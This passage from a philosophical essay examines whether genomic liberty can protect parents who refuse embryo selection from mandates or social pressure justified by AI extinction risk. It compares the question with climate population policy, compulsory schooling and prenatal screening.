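The right limits what the law may do but doesn't settle what parents ought to do. Benson-Tilsen accepts both Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence and procreative altruism, the principle that parents have significant moral reason to select a child who will do more for other people. He opposes writing either principle into law. He can therefore tell a couple that they have a moral reason to have a child who might help with AI, and still insist that nobody may force them to.

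He models the right on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which does not simply protect freedom of thought in general but names particular freedoms, such as religion and the press, that legislators may want to restrict. His own list of specially protected liberties has five entries:

- **Non-intervention:** parents have a "very strong" right not to intervene in a child's genome, either at all or in any particular respect.
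- **Propagative:** they may pass on their own genes and traits, so deaf parents may choose to have a deaf child.
- **Typicalization:** they may bring a child closer to the average, for example by raising an expected IQ of 85 to 95.
- **Beneficent:** they may make well-informed choices that a reasonable person would see as aimed at the child's wellbeing.
- **Altruistic:** they may make well-informed choices aimed at having a child who will benefit others, perhaps through scientific discoveries.

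Under altruistic liberty, parents who share the AI-risk motive may choose a gifted child for humanity's sake, but the state may not make that choice for them.

Non-intervention liberty protects people who don't want to use the technology. Benson-Tilsen expects that some people will always find it abhorrent, for instance because they believe embryos are human lives. He thinks a society that develops it anyway owes them at least a guarantee that nobody will force them to use it. He says any encroachment on that guarantee would be a betrayal.

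The scheme would also rule out some non-coercive policies that the AI-risk argument could support. Benson-Tilsen would let the state give every couple a voucher for reprogenetics, but not a voucher that is valid only for having a non-autistic child. By the same rule, the state could not pay parents extra for choosing high intelligence. For a consequentialist, the cheapest alternative to a mandate is to pay a small number of willing parents to have exceptionally gifted children, and the rule would forbid this if the payment depended on the trait.

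Genomic liberty also does not cover every coercive reproductive policy. It rules out a mandate, but Benson-Tilsen treats the right to have children at all as a separate right that the law already protects, so the case against forced sterilisation has to rest on that right. Genomic liberty also does not apply to a state that makes children itself. He says international bodies may restrict such programmes as much as they like, but the principle does not require them to. The objection to a state taking eggs from gifted women by force therefore has to rest on the women's rights over their own bodies.

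### Whether the exceptions reach parents who refuse

Benson-Tilsen lists six kinds of choice that a state could regulate without violating genomic liberty. Nearly all his examples involve parents who do something unusual to a child's genes, but a government that wanted a mandate would try to apply these exceptions to parents who do nothing.

| Exception | Example | Could a government use it against refusal? |
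|---|---|---|
| Clearly very unsafe choices | A genome with many variants found in no other human | Yes, if engineered children became so healthy that ordinary conception looked dangerous |
| Removing a core part of human nature | A child without empathy or a conscience | Hardly |
| Extreme negative externalities (severe harm to other citizens) | A child selected for traits that make extreme psychopathy likely | Yes, if failing to help others counts as harming them |
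| Using someone's DNA without consent | Cloning a stranger | No |
| Parents who severely lack mental capacity | Parents who cannot judge what traits to give a child | No, because it covers only "alterations" |
| Making a child permanently unable to communicate | A child who cannot understand or use language | Possibly; Benson-Tilsen is undecided |

The wording could be read as applying the exceptions to parents who refuse embryo selection. Only the exception about mental capacity refers to "alterations", while four of the others refer to "genomic choices", and declining embryo selection is a choice in the ordinary sense. But when Benson-Tilsen discusses non-intervention liberty, he says he would consider an exception in only one case, that of children who could never communicate. This implies that the exceptions for safety and externalities do not apply to refusal.

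Benson-Tilsen came close to saying so when he answered a different concern. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* thought his principles left no plausible way to stop parents from competing to have ever taller sons. He replied that he was not an absolutist about genomic liberty, and that the state could intervene in some choices, "only, or almost only, to prevent certain active changes". He suggested that a referendum might ban a particular choice if 95% of voters agreed. The exceptions therefore seem to cover active choices, though "almost only" leaves a small gap. He could close it by stating that no exception ever permits the state to require an intervention.

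That sentence would matter because of the externality exception. In the invented mandate, 50 million couples together save 4.1 million lives in expectation, so each refusal leads to 0.08 expected deaths among other people. Deliberately having a child with an 8% chance of killing someone would lead to the same number of expected deaths, and a government might well want to prohibit that. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, each refusal means 100,000 fewer lives saved in expectation. An official who looked only at these numbers could easily call refusal an extreme negative externality.

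Benson-Tilsen has two possible answers. One is that, as he says elsewhere in the discussion of externalities, a harm must be clear, probable and large before it can justify overriding genomic liberty. One couple's refusal has about a one-in-100-billion chance of determining whether humanity survives, so the harm is neither clear nor probable. This answer depends on considering couples one at a time. A government would reply that it is regulating all 50 million together, but even then the mandate has only a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing extinction.

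The better answer is that the couple have only failed to provide a possible benefit, whereas parents who select for psychopathy create a new danger. If every failure to provide a benefit counted as a negative externality, the state could also regulate someone who might have become a brilliant surgeon but chose to play the guitar.

A narrower mandate could apply only to people already having IVF. If an infertile couple had five healthy embryos, for example, the law could forbid the clinic to implant any except the one with the highest predicted IQ. Such a law would affect roughly 90,000 births a year in the United States. It would require no additional hormones or surgery, so the objection to forced medical treatment would be much weaker. Non-intervention liberty would still apply, because Benson-Tilsen says that parents who use the technology may leave any given trait alone. Yet he also describes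 the liberty as a ban on requiring parents to "actively alter" a genome, and choosing among embryos alters none of them. He clearly means the liberty to cover selection, but a legislator could use that wording to argue that it doesn't.

### Children who could never communicate

Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive naturally will never be able to use language or express feelings, and that embryo selection would prevent the condition. The child might suffer for a lifetime without being able to tell anyone. Benson-Tilsen calls having such a child unthinkable, but he also regards any mandate as an extreme and dangerous encroachment on liberty. Though unsure what to think, he leans towards opposing a mandate even in this case, hoping that nearly all such parents would choose to prevent the condition.

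He hesitates because a child who can never communicate cannot object to the parents' choice, and he expects a free system to correct its mistakes through such objections. Children whose parents chose their genes will grow up and say what they think of the choice, and if many of them object, clinics and perhaps legislators can respond. He told one commenter that he would probably support regulation if blind people whose parents had made them blind later said it should never have happened.

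A mandate for this case would not bring the AI-risk motive into reproductive policy, because it would be justified by the child's own interests and apply only to couples who faced that risk. It would still establish that the state may sometimes require an intervention, but this exception gives the state no reason to override a couple's decision not to select for intelligence. A defender of the AI-risk mandate might argue that extinction would silence every future child, but the couple's decision leaves their child able to speak, and AI would cause the silencing.

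### Whether the barrier would last

Benson-Tilsen's critics mostly doubt that other people would follow his rules. One commenter on *New cause area* accepted that Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid coercion, but told him that he was not in charge of society. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said this was why he didn't think a list of good and bad uses was enough. He said he wants to work out what attitude society as a whole could take, and whom to consult about it. Another commenter, on *The principle of genomic liberty*, argued that laws depend on culture and that even the First Amendment would not survive if Americans stopped believing in it. Benson-Tilsen replied that his principle is itself a proposed piece of culture.

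He is candid in these replies, but he concedes that the protection does not exist yet. He is trying to speed up the technology and persuade people of the principle at the same time, and the technology could easily arrive first. His position isn't inconsistent, but he has to accept some risk that his work will help people who reject his principle.

Benson-Tilsen points out that no authoritarian government seems to force IVF on its people now. He argues that controlling reproduction is inherently difficult, because a state would have to use mass violence to stop people from conceiving naturally. IVF also needs ultrasound, anaesthetists and surgeons, and a genetic score built from one population's data often works poorly in another. He would oppose research on a genetic score for obedience, and he suggests international rules such as a ban on coercing anyone to have children.

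The practical obstacles might stop a poor dictatorship, but they are unlikely to stop a rich and determined one. China's enforcement of its one-child policy shows that violence on that scale is possible. A government willing to do that would probably also ignore an international rule.

The commenter expected democracies to answer such regimes with mandates of their own. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be strange to give up a technology that could help his own child because somebody else might use it to harm theirs, and that humanity should not progress at the pace of the least moral country. That is a reason to develop the technology, but it doesn't explain how a democracy would resist a mandate once a rival had one. It would help that a rival's selected children would need about twenty years to grow up, since a democracy could spend those years recruiting talented immigrants and making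 the technology free. If the democracy still felt threatened, non-intervention liberty would be under the same pressure that wars have put on other freedoms.

The technology could also change how people see those who refuse it. The commenter who told Benson-Tilsen that he was not in charge imagined Bulgarians embracing enhancement while Romanians banned it, and expected the Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferior. Buchanan found that some eugenicists reconciled sterilisation with a belief in rights by denying that its victims had full moral status. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct group, especially if the technology were cheap and available everywhere. He may be right about modest gains, but gains of 30 or 50 IQ points would be much easier to notice.

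The last threat comes from the advocates. Benson-Tilsen says that reducing existential risk should be the top priority among causes. Advocates who share that view could spend twenty years working on reprogenetics because they believe it may save humanity. If the technology works but few parents want it, and a pause in AI development is about to collapse, they would have a very strong motive to abandon the firewall, as well as the expertise and political contacts to do it.

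Public commitments would make this harder, because opponents could hold advocates to them. It would also help if most supporters came to want the technology for their own children's health, since people who feared AI would then be a minority in the movement. But Benson-Tilsen's history of eugenics gives some reason for doubt. When genetics showed that sterilisation would hardly change the gene pool, some eugenicists still supported it, arguing that it saved society the cost of caring for children. Advocates who wanted a mandate because of AI could likewise say it was for children's health. A rule against using the AI-risk argument would not stop them, but non-intervention liberty would, because it forbids the mandate whatever reason they give.

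### If only a mandate could prevent extinction

Suppose that governments have paused AI for several decades, that only people far more intelligent than anyone now alive can make it safe before the pause ends, and that too few parents will volunteer for embryo selection, however much they are offered. In that case, only mandatory embryo selection would save everyone, and it would certainly do so.

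Benson-Tilsen says that if the only way to affect genes were to interfere grievously in people's reproduction, "we would have to find another way", but in this case there is no other way. He also told a commenter who wanted to stop blind parents from using genetic engineering to make their children blind that an expected-value calculation is nowhere near enough to justify forcibly erasing a type of person. But that remark was about which lives are better, and the people involved would not die if he was wrong. His general statements don't settle the question, because he says that benefits to society "almost" never matter, that he is not an absolutist, and that even the specially protected liberties can have exceptions.

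If a defender of the firewall would reject the mandate even when everyone would otherwise die, he turns out to be an absolutist about the right to refuse. If he would allow it, he holds a form of threshold deontology, and the firewall cannot be complete. Somebody has to compare the lives at stake with the right to refuse to know whether the threshold has been reached, and the firewall was supposed to keep that comparison out of policy.

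Barring legislatures, courts and clinics from considering extinction risk when they make rules about reproduction could reduce the problem, provided that only an extraordinary procedure, such as a constitutional amendment, could lift the ban. An ordinary government would then be unable to impose the hypothetical mandate, with its one-in-2,000 chance of success, on the grounds that its expected benefit is large. The ban would not settle whether people should vote for the amendment in the extreme case.

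Apart from that case, the position is consistent, because someone can believe that a consideration is very important and also that it must not influence a particular decision. A juror may have read in a newspaper that the defendant confessed and be sure that the confession is true. If the judge has excluded it because the police obtained it illegally, she still has to reach her verdict without it. Benson-Tilsen can likewise treat extinction risk as a reason to spend his life on reprogenetics and deny that it is a reason to make anyone use the technology.

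He needs to justify excluding the AI-risk motive from reproductive policy. Most of his reasons concern consequences: states have abused power over reproduction, officials are overconfident, and collective goals tend to crowd out individual interests. A consequentialist can accept all of these reasons and support the exclusion, but would have to abandon it if only a mandate could save humanity.

His appeal to a compromise with people who reject the technology goes further, because forcing them to use it would then be a betrayal as well as a mistake. But a promise is not enough to rule out coercion when eight billion lives are at stake, just as a promise to meet a friend for lunch is not enough to justify letting a stranger drown. Also, no one has made such a promise yet.

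The position therefore needs a commitment that does not depend on results. Benson-Tilsen has to hold that the decision whether to intervene in a child's genes belongs to the parents, and that benefits to other people are not a reason to force them, at least short of some extreme threshold. He calls genomic liberty a natural right, which suggests he believes this, but he does not try to prove it. He says the article is mainly meant to explain what the right would be. People who doubt that natural rights exist will see the firewall as a refusal to consider the most important fact about the policy.

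People who do believe in such rights can use his scheme to reject the mandates that critics actually describe. But he asks advocates to be honest about their motives and to state the limits of their aims. By the same standard, he would have to say whether parents could still refuse if their refusal meant extinction. Opponents of the technology would be sensible to ask him this before they agree to the compromise.

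## Pressure on parents short of a legal mandate

A rule against mandates would protect parents from prosecution, but governments, insurers, clinics and neighbours could still make refusing embryo selection expensive or unpleasant. An advocate who supports only voluntary measures therefore has to decide how much pressure counts as coercion. If the danger from AI justifies mild pressure, the advocate also has to explain why it doesn't justify stronger pressure.

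### Where refusal becomes costly

Public-health ethicists often rank policies by how much pressure they apply. *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (Hickey, Rieder and Earl, 2016) cites a ladder that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published in 2007. The ladder runs from doing nothing, or only monitoring a problem, to eliminating choice. The paper arranges policies for reducing births along its own "coercion spectrum", from giving people more choices, through changing their preferences and offering incentives, to outright force.

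The table applies the same idea to embryo selection. Its policies are invented, although Israel's funding of IVF and genetic testing is a real example of an access subsidy.

| Kind of pressure | Embryo-selection policy | What a couple lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A public body publishes independent estimates of what the tests predict | Nothing |
| Access subsidy | The state pays for IVF and testing, whichever embryo the couple choose | Only a treatment they didn't want |
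| Default | IVF clinics score every embryo for IQ unless the patients object | A few minutes, and perhaps some awkwardness |
| Reward | The state pays parents $10,000 for choosing the embryo with the highest IQ score | $10,000 they could have had |
| Penalty | Parents who don't select pay an extra $10,000 in tax | $10,000 they already had |
| Exclusion | Schools or insurers turn away children whose parents didn't select | A service the child needs |
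| Mandate | The law forbids parents to conceive without selection | The freedom to refuse |

Once there is a cash reward, couples who refuse give up money. Free IVF has no value to a couple who don't want it, so the offer gives them no reason to change their minds, but cash is useful even to people who dislike the procedure.

Rewards and penalties are hard to tell apart. Whether a policy offers $10,000 for agreeing or charges $10,000 for refusing, a couple who refuse end up $10,000 worse off than if they had agreed. Hickey and colleagues follow the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who thought the difference was psychological. In his view, a reward leaves people better off than they believe they are entitled to be, and a penalty leaves them worse off.

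That makes the distinction unstable, because what people feel entitled to depends on what others get. Suppose the government funds the $10,000 reward through an equal tax on every birth. As more parents select, the reward increasingly becomes a charge on those who refuse. If 10% select, the tax is $1,000, so those who select gain $9,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000. If 90% select, the tax is $9,000, so those who select gain only $1,000 and those who refuse lose $9,000.

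Hickey and colleagues call an offer coercive when the consequences of refusing it are severe enough to undermine a person's genuine freedom to refuse. By that standard, the same penalty can coerce one family and not another. A $10,000 tax is a third of a year's income for a family earning $30,000, but 1% for a family earning $1 million.

Exclusion can coerce almost anyone. In *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Susan Levin points out that American laws make immunisation a condition of school admission, though most states allow religious exemptions. Nobody vaccinates children by force, but parents who refuse without an exemption must find another way to educate them. A law that made embryo selection a condition of school admission would, in practice, be a mandate.

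### Stopping before force in climate policy

Hickey and colleagues face a problem similar to that of embryo selection advocates. They believe that climate change threatens catastrophe and that changing how people reproduce would help, but they don't want to defend force. They cite an estimate that if women had half a child fewer on average, this would provide 16% to 29% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050.

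The paper proposes starting with education and health care for women, which lower birth rates without any pressure. But these take decades to have much effect, so it also supports persuasion, including emotional appeals in soap operas and advertising, and then financial incentives. Under the slogan "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich", poor people would mostly receive payments for steps such as using contraception, while rich people would mostly lose tax credits or pay a tax for each additional child.

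Hickey and colleagues try to stop short of coercion in two ways. The first is to design policies that avoid the mistakes of India, China and Singapore. They say governments should be open about their aims and results, and should pay prospective parents directly. Officials and recruiters who are rewarded for other people's decisions have a motive to bully those people, as India's sterilisation quotas showed. Governments should also avoid penalties that fall on the poor. In the 1970s, Singapore raised delivery fees for each additional child, which hurt poor mothers but hardly affected rich ones.

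They also draw a moral line at violations of bodily integrity, such as forced sterilisation and forced abortion. They call clearly coercive policies "almost always wrong" and decline to defend them. But they don't explain why this limit should still apply when the stakes are higher, and other parts of their argument suggest that it might not. To the objection that a large payment could overwhelm someone's free choice, they reply partly that autonomy is not the only moral value and that preventing serious climate harm can outweigh whatever remains of the objection. They also say that even their modest measures might be unacceptable if having children didn't affect issues like climate change.

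The size of the danger determines how much pressure they will accept, and only their objection to violating people's bodies keeps them from accepting force. This position is consistent, but the argument from catastrophe does not support that objection. An advocate of embryo selection who reasons this way also needs a side constraint.

The climate argument also supports more pressure than the AI-risk argument does. Hickey and colleagues justify penalties for the rich because the rich contribute more to global warming, but a couple who refuse embryo selection do not add to the danger from AI. Urgency is also a weaker reason for penalties in the AI case, because having one fewer child reduces emissions from the start, while a selected child could help with AI risk only after growing up.

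Payments also raise a harder problem for embryo selection than for birth control. Hickey and colleagues can say that most people who accept money to have fewer children will be no worse off, since research suggests that more children don't generally make parents happier. But a woman who accepts money to select an embryo has to go through IVF, and poor women would be the most tempted. In a related criticism, Zacharias (2021) argues in *Fewer of Whom?* that climate-based population policies infringe the reproductive autonomy of marginalised people, whose births contribute far less to emissions than the growth and actions of wealthier communities.

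### A duty to the child and a duty to others

Moral argument can put pressure on parents without any payment or penalty. Levin writes that Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane say the law should not enforce procreative beneficence, the duty to select the child expected to have the best life. A doctor who accepts the principle may try to persuade a couple to select, but may not force them.

Procreative beneficence fits the AI-risk case poorly, because that case values gifted children for what they might do for everyone else. In *Procreative Altruism*, Douglas and Devolder (2013) argue that debate about selection has focused on the future child's wellbeing, although the choice can also have large effects on other people. They note that these two considerations can conflict. Suppose one embryo would probably become a cheerful person of ordinary ability, and another a brilliant but anxious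 mathematician. Procreative beneficence favors the first, but procreative altruism may favor the second because it considers the benefit to others.

Neither principle implies that anyone ought to have children. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* points out that both assume a child will be born and concern only which embryo to select. The principles can therefore put pressure on a couple who already want a baby, but they don't support compelling anyone to reproduce.

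A duty to other people is easier to turn into law than procreative beneficence, the duty to have the child with the best life. If a couple implant an embryo with a lower score, the resulting child can't complain that they should have chosen another, because then she would not exist. Nobody else has to be worse off either, so a law enforcing procreative beneficence would punish parents for a victimless act. But if selection would have helped to prevent a catastrophe, the people who might die in it are potential victims, and governments routinely restrict people's freedom to protect others.

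Reproductive freedom protects parents partly because it treats procreation mainly as their own affair, which leaves third parties few grounds for interfering. In *The problem with reproductive freedom*, Cavaliere (2019) argues that this is inadequate because reproductive choices also affect the size and composition of the population. This doesn't entitle the state to interfere whenever it likes, but parents can no longer defend a choice simply by saying it is nobody else's business.

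Savulescu argued that the law should not enforce procreative beneficence. But he and Persson argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory, because they thought human survival might depend on it.

Most duties to help others, such as a duty to donate a kidney, are moral rather than legal. Levin describes an argument that could be used to justify enforcing them. John Harris counts a condition as harmful "relative to possible alternatives", which Levin takes to mean that parents do harm whenever they fail to use an available enhancement. Preventing harm is the standard justification for public-health laws, so an official who accepted Harris's definition could argue for a legal duty by claiming that ordinary conception harms everyone whom a more gifted child might have saved. Supporters of procreative altruism can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the definition.

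Levin thinks Savulescu and Kahane cannot keep their principle out of the law because its basis is utilitarian, and utilitarians do not value autonomy for its own sake. She is right about someone who is a utilitarian about everything. But a person can believe that parents should choose the child with the best life and also that they have a right not to, just as most people think adultery is wrong but don't want the police to investigate it.

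Levin also writes that Bostrom favors pressure through health insurance, health care and education to prepare society for legal mandates. She quotes no passage from him, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his 2005 essay, which defended the right to refuse enhancement.

### The comparison with compulsory schooling

An advocate might try to avoid these difficulties by leaving AI out and defending selection purely for the child's sake. The law professor Dov Fox (2009) argues in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics* that this leads to compulsion too. Liberal eugenics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, would rely on parents' free choice and pluralist values, unlike the coercive state programmes of the past. Fox's argument runs:

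1. A liberal state makes parents provide health care and basic education, because children need them to become autonomous adults.
2. Some heritable traits, such as resistance to disease and general cognitive functioning, are also useful for almost any way of life.
3. Safe and effective genetic enhancement of these traits would serve the same interest in autonomy.
4. So a liberal state should make that enhancement compulsory too.

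Fox calls such traits "natural primary goods", adapting the philosopher John Rawls's term "social primary goods", which covers things like income and basic liberties that people want whatever their other aims. But Fox does not want the mandate. He regards the conclusion as a reductio of liberal theory, and in *Does Individuality Save Eugenics?* (2013) he repeats that he offers the analogy to expose what he sees as untenable implications.

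Fox's argument has the same form as the charge against the AI-risk case, but it doesn't depend on expected value or extinction. It is therefore a problem for Benson-Tilsen's firewall, under which society should judge reprogenetics by what it does for parents and children. If Fox is right, that standard also leads to a mandate.

One good liberal reply is that schooling benefits a child who already exists, whereas embryo selection determines which child will exist. Parents who don't select haven't deprived their child of anything, because selection would have produced somebody else. Fox says in his 2013 essay that genetic engineering resembles child-rearing "at least after conception", and his argument is stronger for editing an embryo that will become a particular child than for selecting among embryos.

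The burden also falls on a different person. A school attendance law restricts what parents may do with their child, but it doesn't require the mother to have surgery. Liberals can think a child's interests justify restricting parents in this way without justifying a surgery requirement.

Compulsory schooling also aims at a basic minimum. The state makes parents ensure that a child learns to read, but it doesn't make them hire the best tutor. By analogy, it might require them to prevent a severe cognitive disability, but not to add six IQ points to a child who would be capable anyway. This reply matters most for AI risk, because a law that guaranteed every child ordinary ability would do little to produce the exceptional researchers advocates hope for.

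The philosopher Teun Dekker, as Fox reports, objects that the argument does not go far enough, because it still lets parents choose traits that suit some plans of life and not others. He thinks a liberal cannot justify such control over the next generation by appealing to the parents' own ideals. His objection would count against parents who selected a child for unusual mathematical talent so that she might work on AI safety. Many liberals will find this too strict, since parents already steer their children towards music, sport or religion. But children can later give up any of these, unlike the genes their parents selected.

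Liberals can also start from a presumption of freedom. In *Privatizing Procreative Liberty in the Shadow of Eugenics*, Fox describes the legal scholar John Robertson's theory that people should be free to use reproductive technology to choose a child's traits unless the state has very good reasons to stop them. A similar presumption could protect parents who don't want to choose. It would defeat a mandate that offered each child a small advantage, but a government that expected human extinction would say it had a very good reason.

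### The exchange over "epilogenics"

An argument on an internet forum shows that people can worry about a moral duty even when nobody proposes a law. *Use "Epilogenics" instead of "Eugenics" in most circumstances* asked readers to use the new word for non-coercive genetic improvement. It supports embryo selection for intelligence, health and happiness, and its main concern is that selected children will not have time to grow up before AI transforms the world.

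One critic replied that the word would not stop anyone from sliding from enabling genetic changes to encouraging and then enforcing them. The critic also cited an earlier discussion in which somebody had said that all parents who could afford embryo selection were probably morally obliged to use it. The critic had expected the author to firmly reject this, but the author had only doubted whether to agree "yet" and had added, "I can see the case being made for it".

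The quotation is accurate but omits the author's next point, that iodine supplements in poor countries would raise average IQ far more cheaply, though they wouldn't produce more geniuses. So the author was weighing costs and benefits, not proposing that anyone should have to select.

In reply to the critic, the author distinguished moral from legal obligations, saying that people ought to give money to effective charities but should have the right not to. The author also said that there should be a limit on using the state to enforce one's own moral standards, and that embryo selection was not yet cost-effective enough to be even a moral duty.

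That is a good answer to the charge of supporting coercion. But the word "yet" means parents could have the duty once the price falls. The limit on state power would still protect those who refuse, but they might not have the author's moral approval. The author also said that the reasoning behind public funding for schools would one day justify subsidising embryo selection, because society has a strong interest in a healthy and productive next generation. This comparison is risky for an opponent of mandates, since most countries that fund schools also make children attend them. The author needs the replies to Fox to support subsidies without also supporting mandates.

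The critic had also asked how parents would remain free to refuse in practice, and imagined a teacher complaining that a disabled pupil's parents should have selected a different embryo. The author admitted having thought less about such problems because of the danger from AI, but suggested separate schools for children of different abilities, a universal basic income, and subsidies for embryo selection. The income would help people whose genes put them at a disadvantage. None of these measures would stop a teacher from blaming the parents, though, and separate schools might make the division more obvious.

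The critic's main evidence was prenatal screening for Down syndrome, which many countries offer and parents may decline. By the critic's rough figures, about 85% of pregnant women in Iceland accept screening, and 80% to 85% of those with a positive result have an abortion. This implies that about 70% of affected pregnancies end in abortion, if the tests miss few cases. According to the critic, parents of children with the condition are increasingly asked why they didn't have an abortion. Yet in a survey of 2,044 parents of people with Down syndrome, only 4% regretted having the child. Some parents may have been reluctant to admit regret, but 4% is still far lower than one might expect from the abortion rate.

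If information and encouragement can persuade most people to act, a mandate would add little, which weakens the case for one. But the few parents who refuse would then stand out more, and others may start to blame them for their child's condition. The comparison between Down syndrome and IQ is limited, because a Down syndrome diagnosis is far more informative than a polygenic score, and a difference of a few IQ points is usually invisible.

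### Protecting parents from social pressure

Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of pressure "soft eugenics". He doesn't want to eliminate it, since people influence one another's private decisions all the time, but he worries that if parents always follow the consensus, society will in effect choose their children's genes for them. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* proposes several protections in addition to genomic liberty:

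- Clinics would keep parents' genomic choices private, perhaps as a legal duty.
- Genetic counsellors would explain the options and discourage rushed decisions, but usually avoid steering parents towards a particular choice.
- People would treat a couple's choices much as they treat religion or love, and generally keep their opinions to themselves.
- Laws or social norms would discourage insurers, employers and schools from treating people differently because of their genes.
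- Clinics would let parents choose traits separately, so that whoever designed a single "health index" didn't make the decision for them.

A strict privacy law would keep a government from learning which embryo a couple chose, so it couldn't reward couples for choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ or tax those who didn't. It could still pay for everyone's treatment, because it would need to know only that a couple had visited a clinic. To put more pressure on parents, it would have to repeal the law openly. The law would not protect couples who avoid clinics altogether, since the state could easily see that they hadn't used IVF.

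Privacy also offers little protection from competition. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), who consider polygenic embryo selection dangerously underregulated, quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, suggesting that parents would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose such a test existed, half of all applicants had been selected with it, and the university admitted the same number of students as before. The selected applicants' chances would rise by half and everyone else's would fall by half. Parents who refused the test would therefore put their child at a disadvantage, even if no official penalised them and nobody knew who had used it.

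Benson-Tilsen asks parents not to choose traits that only give their child an advantage over other children, and he would accept some stigma against doing so. Such appeals may not work, because each family gains by ignoring them. Intelligence is also harder to classify in this way than height. It helps a child compete for a university place, but it may help her cure a disease too, so parents can always say they chose it for the wider benefit.

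His rules for social pressure also limit how advocates may use the AI-risk argument. He thinks people should generally not appeal to society's interests when stigmatizing genomic choices. An advocate could still publish an essay saying that more gifted children might save humanity. But a counsellor who told a hesitant couple that their refusal would lead to 0.08 more deaths in expectation, the figure from the invented mandate, would be using other people's survival to push them towards IVF. His norms rule this out even if the figure were correct.

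In practice, published arguments for embryo selection are hard to separate from conversations in the clinic. If advocates persuade the public that clever children are humanity's best hope, couples will have heard the argument from their friends before they arrive, even if the counsellor never mentions it.
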